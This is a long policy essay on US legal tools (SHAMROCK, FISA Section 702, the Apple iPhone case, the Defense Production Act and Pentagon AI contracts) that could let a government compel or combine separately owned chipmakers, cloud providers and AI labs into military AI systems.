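In 1947 the companies demanded new assurances. Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that their help was essential and that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 his office asked Congress to change the law that made the disclosures legally doubtful. A Senate committee approved the amendment, but not unanimously, and the Defense Department dropped it to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949, apparently for the last time. After that, mid-level managers continued the arrangement, assuming someone had checked it at the start. Senator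 Frank Church, who chaired the Church Committee, told a public session in November 1975 that the companies had decided at the outset not to keep any documents.

The operation, codenamed SHAMROCK, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. RCA and ITT supplied nearly all their international traffic. Western Union sorted its own traffic and handed over only certain foreign messages, and it stopped participating in 1972. In the operation's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

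The purpose of the program changed. In the 1960s RCA and ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape, which the NSA could copy and sort electronically by name. In 1967 the Army asked the agency to look for foreign influence on American peace and Black power activists, and other agencies added names to a watch list. By 1973 the FBI alone had more than 600 people and organizations on it. None of the companies seems to have known that the NSA was looking for anything except foreign traffic, and no company official could remember asking what the agency was looking for.

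A program for reading foreign governments' cables had therefore become a way to watch the government's critics, and the government had not needed the companies' consent to the change. The NSA's former deputy director testified that, as far as he knew, no president since Truman had been aware of SHAMROCK. A faction that inherited such an arrangement might not have to persuade anyone outside the agency.

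The NSA dropped the watch list in 1973, largely because criminal trials could have exposed it. SHAMROCK ended in May 1975, four months after the Senate set up the Church Committee. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to approve foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

### After 2001: cooperation, refusal and immunity

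In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some communications without going to that court. Telephone companies again helped because they were assured, this time in writing, that the president had approved the program and that it was lawful. The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then described equipment in a San Francisco building that sent copies of internet traffic to a room where the NSA controlled access.

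Qwest, the main telephone company in 14 mostly western states, reportedly said no. USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA had asked several carriers for their customers' call records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, said Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, and refused when he learned that it did not. (The newspaper later said it could not confirm that two of the other carriers it named, Verizon and BellSouth, had contracted with the NSA to supply records.)

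Nacchio also claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by denying it a contract. He said this while defending himself against insider trading charges. A jury convicted him in 2007, and no court tested his claim about the contract. The evidence that Qwest refused is fairly good, but the evidence that the NSA punished it for refusing is much weaker.

Qwest's refusal left a gap in the NSA's records but did not stop the program. The NSA could still learn about many of Qwest's customers from the carriers of the people they spoke to. An AI lab's refusal might leave a smaller gap, because leading AI models can do much the same work, whereas each carrier has records that nobody else has.

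Customers filed about 40 lawsuits against the carriers. In July 2008 Congress ended them with the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written assurance of the kind just described. The company did not have to show that the program had been legal. A federal judge dismissed the main group of cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

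Congress had now given the carriers the protection that Forrestal could not promise in 1947. A company that receives a doubtful request in the future has some reason to expect the same protection, so it is less likely to refuse.

### How a Section 702 directive reaches a company

The 2008 act also replaced informal assurances with a compulsory procedure, Section 702. It works as follows.

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. It sets rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect. It covers broad categories of intelligence, which Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) lists as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking.
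2. The FISA court reviews the certification and either approves it for up to a year or orders changes.
3. The government sends a secret directive to each company whose help it wants. The company must comply. The government pays for the help and the law protects the company from lawsuits over it.
4. The NSA chooses its targets, who must be foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad. It sends the company identifiers such as email addresses. No judge approves individual targets.
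5. The company hands over the targets' communications, and the government can search them alongside what other companies have supplied.

The NSA called this way of collecting from internet companies PRISM. Slides that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 named nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Several of them denied giving the government direct access to their servers, which is consistent with the procedure above. According to a 2011 court opinion, the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91% of them from such companies.

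Communications collected under Section 702 include messages from Americans who were in contact with a target, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that FBI analysts improperly searched for information about racial justice protests and political figures. The government does not need a new directive for such a search because it already has the data.

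A company can challenge a directive in the FISA court, as Yahoo did. In November 2007 it received directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary predecessor of Section 702, and refused to comply. The court ruled against it in April 2008. Yahoo still did not comply while it tried to appeal, so the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, four weeks of refusal would have cost $26 million and eight weeks about $446 million, roughly two-thirds of Yahoo's profit for 2007. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August.

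Yahoo delayed the government for about six months, much longer than the telegraph companies had. But it fought alone, because the case was secret and the published version of the appeal ruling left out its name until 2013. A company thinking of refusing before then could not know who had already tried. The next challenge would probably be shorter, because the FISA court has already reviewed the statute and has 30 days to rule on a challenge, as Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center points out in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

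### Whether the law covers data centers

Section 702 originally applied to telephone companies, email services, cloud services and other communications companies with access to messages. In 2022 the FISA court decided that one company, whose name it kept secret, was not covered, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times reported that the company ran a data center for cloud computing.

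Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the law to any other service provider with access to equipment that is or might be used to transmit or store communications. It exempted a few kinds of places, such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Critics, including Senator Ron Wyden, objected that the new wording could cover almost any business that maintains computers or wiring. The Justice Department promised to use it only for the type of company in the court case, but that promise is not part of the statute.

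In the AI supply chain, the definition clearly covers cloud companies, most of which were already covered, and it now also covers landlords who rent out data center space without handling anyone's messages. It probably covers a frontier lab that runs a public chatbot, although no published ruling settles this. It probably doesn't cover a chipmaker that only sells processors, because the chipmaker has no access to them after delivery. Ownership makes no difference, so an independent cloud company and Google Cloud would receive the same directive.

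### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it to April 30, and then for about six more weeks. The House passed a three-year renewal, but on June 5 the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence, and most Democrats refused to support even a short extension while he held the post. The House rejected such an extension 198–218 on June 11, and the law expired the next day.

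Collection continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing court orders and directives stay in force until their own expiry dates, and companies keep the same protection from lawsuits. The FISA court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. In 2008, the court enforced directives against Yahoo under the Protect America Act after that law had expired. The current court approval runs until March 17, 2027, so the government can still compel companies for nine months after the statute ends.

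Some telecommunications carriers had said they might stop taking part if the law lapsed (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). Senator Chuck Grassley predicted litigation and a possible halt in collection, while a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union expected no immediate consequences (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, 2026). The lawyer's prediction has been more accurate so far. The new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline, although he worried that companies might refuse (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, 2026).

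In early December, Congress had still not renewed the law. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that some senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets, while Wyden and others want a warrant requirement first. Trump has said he will oppose a renewal that does not come with his elections bill.

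If Congress passes nothing by March 17, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton asked the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap left by a lapse. If the president issued such an order, companies would have to decide whether to rely on a president's word, as they did in 2001.

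Outsiders still see little of this. The FISA court's opinion of March 17, 2026, reportedly found that FBI search tools let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires. The court still allowed another year of collection. The government had to publish the opinion or a summary by September 13 but had not done so by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702 without a public account of how the agencies had used it.

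### From handing over data to writing software

A Section 702 directive obliges a company to provide the information, facilities or assistance needed to collect foreign intelligence. It cannot require a lab to train a model for the government. It is also a poor tool for obtaining the weights of an American model, because the government may not target Americans under Section 702, and FISA counts American corporations as Americans. The precedent is therefore good evidence that a government can pool what separate companies hold, and much weaker evidence that it can direct what they make. (Pooled data would still be more useful to a government that had a capable model from some other source, since a model could read far more messages than the NSA's analysts ever could.)

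The best-known court case over forcing a company to write software for the government ended without settling whether the government can do so. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not unlock an iPhone one of them had used. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to disable the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had relied on the same law to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialed numbers.

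Apple refused. It estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the order was an unreasonable burden, that Congress had never granted such a power, and that forcing engineers to write code violated their freedom of speech. In a separate case, a judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request that did not even involve new software. The day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it said it had opened the phone with outside help. The government then withdrew its request, so no higher court ruled on the question.

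Apple kept refusing to help, but the FBI got the phone's data because someone else could extract it. A government that wanted a model's refusals removed could similarly try having other engineers retrain the model, if it had the weights. Without the weights, it would need the lab's help or a different model. Whether the Defense Production Act could compel that help is a separate question.

Apple could also fight in public, which a company under a secret order cannot do. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to scan all its users' incoming email for the government. Yahoo called the report misleading, and other accounts described the tool as a modified spam filter that Yahoo used under an individual FISA court order. According to Reuters, Yahoo's leaders had not told the company's security team, which found the program and at first thought hackers had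 installed it.

In the Apple case, government lawyers also noted in a brief that if Apple preferred not to write the software, it could hand over its source code and the electronic signature that iPhones require, so that the FBI could do the work itself. They had not asked for this at first because they expected Apple to like it even less. Similarly, an AI lab that won the right not to retrain its model could face a demand for the weights instead.

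## The Defense Production Act applied to chips, clouds and models

The Defense Production Act lets the American government decide whose orders a company fills first and, on some readings, what the company makes. A president who wanted chips, computing and models from three separate companies, without buying or seizing the companies, would probably use the act first. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, and modeled it on the powers the War Production Board had used.

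### The powers that are left

Congress let four of the act's original seven titles expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. One was Title II, which had allowed the president to requisition property. The president therefore can't use today's act to take a chip, a building or a model from its owner, but he can make a company sell to the government before it serves anyone else.

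That power comes from section 101, in Title I. The president may give priority to any contract or order, other than an employment contract, and require any company he finds capable of filling it to accept it. He only has to deem the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He may also allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them and how much. Congress added critical infrastructure to the definition of national defense in 2003, and Dodge argues that this comfortably covers cloud computing.

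Section 101 requires the president to make two additional findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that he can't otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The statute requires these findings only for controlling general distribution, although Dodge and the Congressional Research Service both describe them as conditions for any use of Title I. The Defense Department puts ratings on roughly 300,000 orders a year without making these findings.

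Title III lets the government use money instead of orders. It can make or guarantee loans, buy goods, and promise to buy future output. In October 2026, the administration said it would spend $150 million under the act to increase fuel production. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* expected little effect, because American refineries had no spare capacity. Chip factories already running at full capacity would have the same problem.

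Three sections of Title VII matter here. Section 705 lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what an industry could produce. Section 707 protects companies that obey orders under the act. Section 708 lets competitors make joint plans under government sponsorship.

### When a supplier can refuse

A Commerce Department regulation, *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, sets out the procedure for applying section 101. Rated orders are either DO or DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. Only the defense secretary or deputy defense secretary can approve a program for DX, which helps to prevent the overuse that made the A-1 ratings of 1941 useless.

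A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In some emergencies it can have as little as six hours. The regulation allows only a few reasons for rejection:

- The supplier can't deliver by the requested date. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet.
- The order would interfere with an order it has already accepted that has an equal or higher rating.
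- The customer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier doesn't sell that item or perform that service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has not filled an order for it in the past two years.

The list doesn't include objections to what the government will do with the product. Section 104 of the act makes one partial exception. Officials can't make a company help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president personally, or Congress, has authorized it.

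The own-use exception favors integrated companies. A company that designs chips only for its own data centers, or keeps its best model for internal research, could refuse to sell either one. A separated chipmaker has no such excuse, because it lives by selling chips. Structural separation would therefore push more of the AI stack into the open market, where a rated order can reach it. (The exception appears in the regulation and not in the statute, so the Commerce Department could remove it.)

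Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The penalties for cheating under the Controlled Materials Plan in 1943 were the same. The fine is negligible for a company like Nvidia, and executives would worry more about prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a judge can impose much larger fines for contempt if the company still refuses. Yahoo, for example, faced fines of $250,000 a day over surveillance directives.

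### An act that keeps almost expiring

Most of these powers are temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Congress ended the second lapse by extending the act to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense bill then moved the expiration date to September 30, according to the paper's February 2026 update.

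On September 2 President Trump signed H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending law that funds the government through December 11 and extends various other programs, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Defense Production Act's expiry to the same day. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs that the signed law extended, so the Act now expires on December 11, 2026. As of November 30, Congress was discussing another stopgap lasting until February or March but had not passed one, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

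The government would keep some of its powers if the act lapsed. During the 2025 lapse, agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, but they could arguably place new rated orders under open-ended contracts that already had a rating. Sections 707 and 708 have no expiry date, and neither does section 3816, the draft-era seizure law, which includes its own power to put military orders first. A government that had signed a broad rated contract with a cloud company could probably keep placing orders under it for some time after the act expired.

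### Buying a public cloud

Dodge's plan for a public cloud combines Titles I and III. The president would declare that AI processors are essential to the national defense and that private suppliers won't provide enough of them. The president could cite security weaknesses at private cloud companies as a reason for the government to have its own cloud. The government would buy the chips with Title III funds and use a priority order under Title I to move to the front of the line. Title III purchases are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Dodge accepts that buying scarce chips this way could displace important private uses.

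When Dodge wrote in 2024, money was the main limit on the plan. The fund that pays for Title III can carry over no more than $750 million each year, apart from new appropriations. Dodge thought the fund could buy thousands of Nvidia's H100 processors. At about $30,000 each, the full $750 million would buy 25,000. For comparison, Dodge cites an estimate that Microsoft needed 160,000 processors, in 20,000 eight-chip servers, to add ChatGPT to its search engine.

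That limit may be loosening. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion under the act for fiscal 2027. The request was for munitions, chemicals and minerals, among other things, but the same sum would buy about a million H100s. A government with its own cloud on that scale would hold two of the three layers, chips and clouds, but would still need a model. A rule forbidding companies to own both chips and clouds would not apply to it.

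### One order in each layer

In the opening example, a government wants a military model from a chipmaker, a cloud company and a frontier lab, all separately owned. Its legal basis for giving orders is strongest for the chipmaker, weaker for the cloud company and weakest for the lab.

| What the government orders | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Accelerators from an American chip designer | Settled |
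| Priority at a chip factory in Taiwan | Settled that the act does not reach it |
| A share of a cloud company's capacity | Arguable, with a strong basis in the text |
| Use of an existing model on the lab's normal terms | Arguable, probably valid |
| Use of the same model without the lab's restrictions | Arguable, closely disputed |
| A retrained or newly built model | Doubtful |
| A copy of the model's weights | Doubtful |

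Suppose the Pentagon places a DX-rated order with Nvidia for 50,000 accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, to be delivered to the cloud company. Nvidia sells these chips to many customers, so it can refuse only over the delivery date. It has to postpone other customers' deliveries if necessary and pass the rating to its American suppliers for any parts it needs. The order might cost $2 billion, which the Pentagon still has to fund.

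The government would place this order itself instead of leaving it to the cloud company, because a contractor generally can't use a passed-on rating to buy production equipment without the Commerce Department's permission. Accelerators that stay in the contractor's data center probably count as production equipment.

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, where an American rating has no legal force. The Pentagon has arrangements with some allied governments that encourage their companies to give American orders priority. South Korea, which makes much of the memory for AI chips, signed one in 2023, but as of 2024 Taiwan had not. A rated order still binds Nvidia, so the government can claim finished chips that TSMC has already made for Nvidia ahead of Nvidia's other customers, even though it can't make TSMC produce more. The act also covers TSMC's plants in Arizona. They began making wafers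 for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in 2025, but at that point the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

The government could place an ordinary rated order for computing with the cloud company, or go further and allocate its capacity. The regulation describes three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A directive can make a company switch a facility from one purpose to another. An allotment limits how much of a resource a company may use for a given purpose, much as the War Production Board did with steel. Companies must accept allocation orders, as they must rated orders.

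The act's text provides good support for allocating computing, because its definition of facilities covers buildings and services relating to their use, which closely describes a data center. This step is arguable mainly because the government has little recent practice with allocation. Before April 2020, when it used the power to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country, it had hardly used it since the Cold War. Under the regulation, the government should also allocate only when priority ratings aren't enough, and should not take a disproportionate share of one company's civilian business. If the allocation covered most of the market, the president would be wise to make the findings about general distribution, although a lawyer might argue that they apply to materials and not to services.

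A court would probably not examine those findings closely if the president made them himself. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges review whether an agency's decision was reasonable, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under the Act. An allocation order from the Commerce Department would be easier to challenge as unreasonable. A cloud company could also claim that the government had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it might not want to, because the government would be a paying customer.

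The lab that rented those machines would have more reason to object. A directive could move the lab's computing to a competitor without ordering the lab to do anything. Allocation therefore gives the government more leverage over a holdout than section 3816 does, since that section only lets the government take the facilities of the company that refused.

The act is hardest to apply to models. If a lab already sells access to a model, a rated order for the same access on the usual terms resembles an order for any other service. Disputes begin when the government wants something the lab doesn't offer, such as a version without the lab's limits on surveillance or weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in such a dispute.

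The government's best argument is that it's asking for the same model. Dropping a contract clause doesn't change the weights, and section 101 covers any company capable of performing. The lab would answer that its usage policy is one of its regular terms of sale, which the regulation allows it to insist on. Section 707 supports the lab because it bars suppliers from giving rated orders worse terms than comparable orders. Congress seems to have assumed that the government would buy on the same terms as everyone else. A lab that had already relaxed its policy for another military customer would have a weaker case.

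Ordering the lab to retrain the model to remove its refusals goes further. The lab could say that it has never sold such a product, which is a recognized reason to reject an order. It could also raise Apple's objection that forcing engineers to write code violates freedom of speech. The government could reply that labs routinely adapt models for large customers, and that the statute's phrase "capable of performance" covers more than the regulation does, with its exception for things a company doesn't sell. A court probably wouldn't accept this without clearer words from Congress. In a lawsuit, the two sides would also disagree about which of Justice Jackson's categories from the steel case applies. The government would argue that Congress has authorized the order, and the lab would respond that Congress let the requisition power expire and never replaced it.

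That history is an even bigger obstacle to demanding the weights. A lab that sells only access has never offered its weights for sale, and making it hand them over looks very much like the requisition that Congress ended in 1953. The government would still have an argument, because the Act's definition of materials includes technical information that is ancillary to using some other product.

Section 707 makes it safer for a company to comply than to refuse, even where the government's case is weak. It protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The telegraph companies wanted this kind of protection in 1947 and couldn't get it. A cloud company that breaks its contract with a lab to obey an allocation order would probably have a complete defense, while a lab that refuses an order and turns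 out to be wrong about the law risks prosecution.

The protection in section 707 doesn't let a company make the government cover its losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two manufacturers that had produced the herbicide Agent Orange under orders backed by the act asked the government to reimburse them for their share of a settlement with veterans. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that section 707 "provides immunity, not indemnity".

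### Ventilators and reporting duties

In March 2020 American hospitals expected to run out of ventilators for COVID-19 patients. Ventec, a small manufacturer near Seattle, was making perhaps 200 a month. General Motors agreed to help and announced the partnership on March 20. On March 27 President Trump accused GM of wasting time and told the health department to use the Defense Production Act to make the company accept ventilator contracts. The department gave GM a rated contract on April 8, for 30,000 ventilators at $489 million.

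The first machines reached hospitals in mid-April, and GM completed the order around the end of August. It had taken two unrelated companies about four weeks to get one's design built in the other's factory. But they had started before the president issued his order, so this is weak evidence of what compulsion can do. The contract and its priority rating helped more to secure money and parts than to persuade GM. By the time GM finished, the feared shortage had passed, and many of the ventilators went into the national stockpile.

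The first major use of the act on AI companies only required them to report information to the government. On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the act to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any developer was known to have used at the time. Companies had to describe their training plans, their safety tests, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of those clusters.

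In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department was using the act to compel these reports. That September the department proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Critics objected that Congress had written section 705 for surveys of the defense industry, not for continuing supervision of a new technology. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no court ruled on the objection.

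Biden's stated purpose was safety, and no company is known to have refused to report. The answers would also give a government most of what it needs to plan a takeover of the stack, including which companies have the computing power and where the weights are. Separate ownership wouldn't hide this information, because the duty applied to every company that met a threshold, whoever owned it. Ending the order took only a president's signature, but Section 705 did not change, so a later president could ask the same questions again.

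### Letting competitors plan together

For every rated order, officials have to know which company to ask, what to ask for, and how the pieces fit together. Section 708 lets the companies do that work themselves, without compulsion, and is the part of the act that most directly enables re-aggregation.

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom he delegates the power, must find that conditions exist "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", in the words quoted by the Congressional Research Service. He does not have to declare an emergency.
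2. Officials draft the agreement with the companies, in consultation with the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. The government must give public notice of the meetings, but can close those that deal with sensitive matters.
3. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. The government then publishes the agreement.
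4. The companies carry it out under government supervision. An agreement lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it.

A company that stays within the agreement has a defense if someone sues or prosecutes it under the antitrust laws. It has to prove that it qualifies, and it loses the defense if it acted in order to violate those laws. The FTC calls this a "limited antitrust exemption".

The oldest large example of companies cooperating under the act is from 1951, when Iran nationalized its oil industry and a British embargo took Iranian oil off the market. Nineteen American oil companies used an agreement under the act to share information and redirect tankers and crude. Within about a year, other producers had replaced the missing oil. Shipping companies have a standing agreement to provide vessels to the Pentagon in an emergency, and in return they get preference for the Pentagon's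 peacetime cargo.

In the latest example, from June 2026, President Trump determined that weak supply chains and limited capacity could impair munitions production, and he delegated the section 708 power to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The war against Iran was drawing down American missile stocks at the time. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, said he had been working on an agreement since about September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. He wanted companies to discuss engineering, materials, electronics and the supply of rocket motors. "These conversations can't happen across companies unless we provide the framework for it," he told reporters (Edwards 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*).

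It's too early to know whether the agreement has produced more missiles, but its preparation shows that the formal route is slow. Cadenazzi had worked on the agreement for about nine months before the president's memorandum. In 2020, almost five months passed between the president's delegation of the power and an agreement on medical supplies. The government moved much faster informally. In early April 2020, the Justice Department told several medical distributors that it would not challenge their cooperation with federal emergency officials.

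A promise from the Justice Department doesn't stop a state or a competitor from suing, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Section 708 also gives companies a defense against those suits. The defense matters much more when the government wants three rival cloud companies to pool their capacity, or several labs to share training methods, than within a single supply chain, where one chipmaker, one cloud company and one lab can already sign lawful contracts with each other. An AI agreement could copy the shipping one, with cloud companies promising half their accelerators in an emergency in exchange for peacetime contracts.

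The safeguards against misuse are mostly inside the executive branch. The attorney general, who has to approve the agreement, serves at the president's pleasure.

A separation statute could obstruct agreements made under section 708, depending on its wording. That section provides a defense only under the antitrust laws, which it defines by reference to a short list of statutes. If Congress passed separation as a new law outside that list, the defense might not apply. Under Ramzanali's bill, a cloud company that received a lab's competitively sensitive information through such an agreement might acquire a forbidden "beneficial interest" in the lab. If Congress instead wrote separation into the Clayton Act, which is on the list, section 708 could excuse the same conduct.

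No company has to join a voluntary agreement, which is an important difference from the German cartel law of 1933. But the government could use the act's other powers on a lab that stayed out. It could reserve cloud capacity for members' work, and the lab would have to find computing elsewhere.

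## Defense and intelligence contracts as a form of integration

The American government buys AI from companies in all three layers, and most of them want the business. It is not known to have used the Defense Production Act to make an AI company supply a model. A purchase requires only money from Congress and a willing seller, not an emergency or a finding of scarcity, but it can still bring a chipmaker, a cloud company and a lab with different owners into one military system.

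### One classified deployment

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for secret work. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies. Five organizations had a part in the system.

1. Anthropic trained the models and supplied them.
2. Amazon Web Services provided the computing. It had built its Secret cloud to the Defense Department's security requirements.
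3. Nvidia made at least some of the chips in that cloud. AWS (2024) had added Nvidia's H100 processors three months earlier, though Anthropic and Palantir did not say whether Claude ran on those or on Amazon's own chips.
4. Palantir built Claude into its platform, which connects a model to an agency's documents and users.
5. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, had accredited Palantir's environment at Impact Level 6, the level for information classified up to secret.

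No company owned the whole chain. Amazon held a stake in Anthropic, but the system did not depend on it. Ramzanali's bill would have required Amazon to sell the stake, but every contract in the chain could have continued. The agencies decided what Claude would read and what tasks to give it.

Google could supply its own chips, cloud and model, but when these come from separately owned companies, a contractor has to connect them, which takes money and some time. Anthropic began work on the necessary approvals and partnerships in 2023, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in its lawsuit against the government. When OpenAI agreed to classified work in February 2026, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, as Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* notes. The delay is probably much shorter for a lab that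 joins after others have built the connections.

### The main agreements

| Date | Agreement | Companies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion |
| July 2025 | Prototype awards | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | $200 million each |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil | Google; OpenAI and xAI joined in August 2026 | Not announced |
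| December 2025 | Genesis Mission agreements | 24 organizations | Not announced |
| May 2026 | Classified networks | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX | Not announced |

The cloud contract replaced a plan to give Microsoft the whole job, which the Pentagon abandoned after a long legal fight. HSToday reports that each of the four winners has a $9 billion ceiling, but a Pentagon spokesperson told ITPro that the four share a single $9 billion ceiling until 2028 (*Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*). The government promised no money at signing and pays only for what it orders.

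The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) made the 2025 awards, which ran for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). Anthropic's first task was to work out possible uses and eventually design a prototype, so the Pentagon may have spent far less than the contract's ceiling.

GenAI.mil gives military staff access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini, and more than 1.3 million people had used the portal within five months. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on August 31.

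The May agreements go furthest toward covering the AI stack. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), lists eight companies that will put their technology on secret and more sensitive networks. They include Nvidia, four companies with large clouds, and several model developers. SpaceX is on the list because it now owns xAI. Reflection, also on the list, had not yet released a model to the public, and Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* how the Pentagon had chosen it. She also asked for the full text of all eight agreements, because the Pentagon had published almost none of the terms.

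President Trump created the Energy Department's Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to connect the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the program's stated aims are scientific, but Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs the energy secretary to use it for national security missions as well.

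Genesis gives the government a stronger position than the Pentagon's contracts do, because the Energy Department already owns large supercomputers and needs only a model from outside. Contractors run the supercomputers at the national laboratories, an arrangement that goes back to the Manhattan Project. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips. If OpenAI left, the government would keep Venado, as it kept the Hanford reactors when DuPont left.

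### Who decides what a model may do

AI companies normally have a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with their models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order, which R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes, also requires the department to use models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Under such a clause the law sets the limits, but government lawyers interpret the law first, often in secret, and a court can correct them only if somebody finds out and is able to sue.

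OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says three uses remain off limits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The contract's wording is weaker than that list. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department dropped its requirement, the restriction would no longer apply. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. But the published text attaches a date only to one directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to revise that directive within 90 days, so a dispute over which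 version applies could soon arise.

The limits on surveillance are firmer. On March 2, three days after reaching the deal, OpenAI added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "deliberate" still leaves room for agencies to collect information about Americans incidentally while monitoring someone else, as happens under Section 702. Warren asked whether the May agreements allow such incidental collection.

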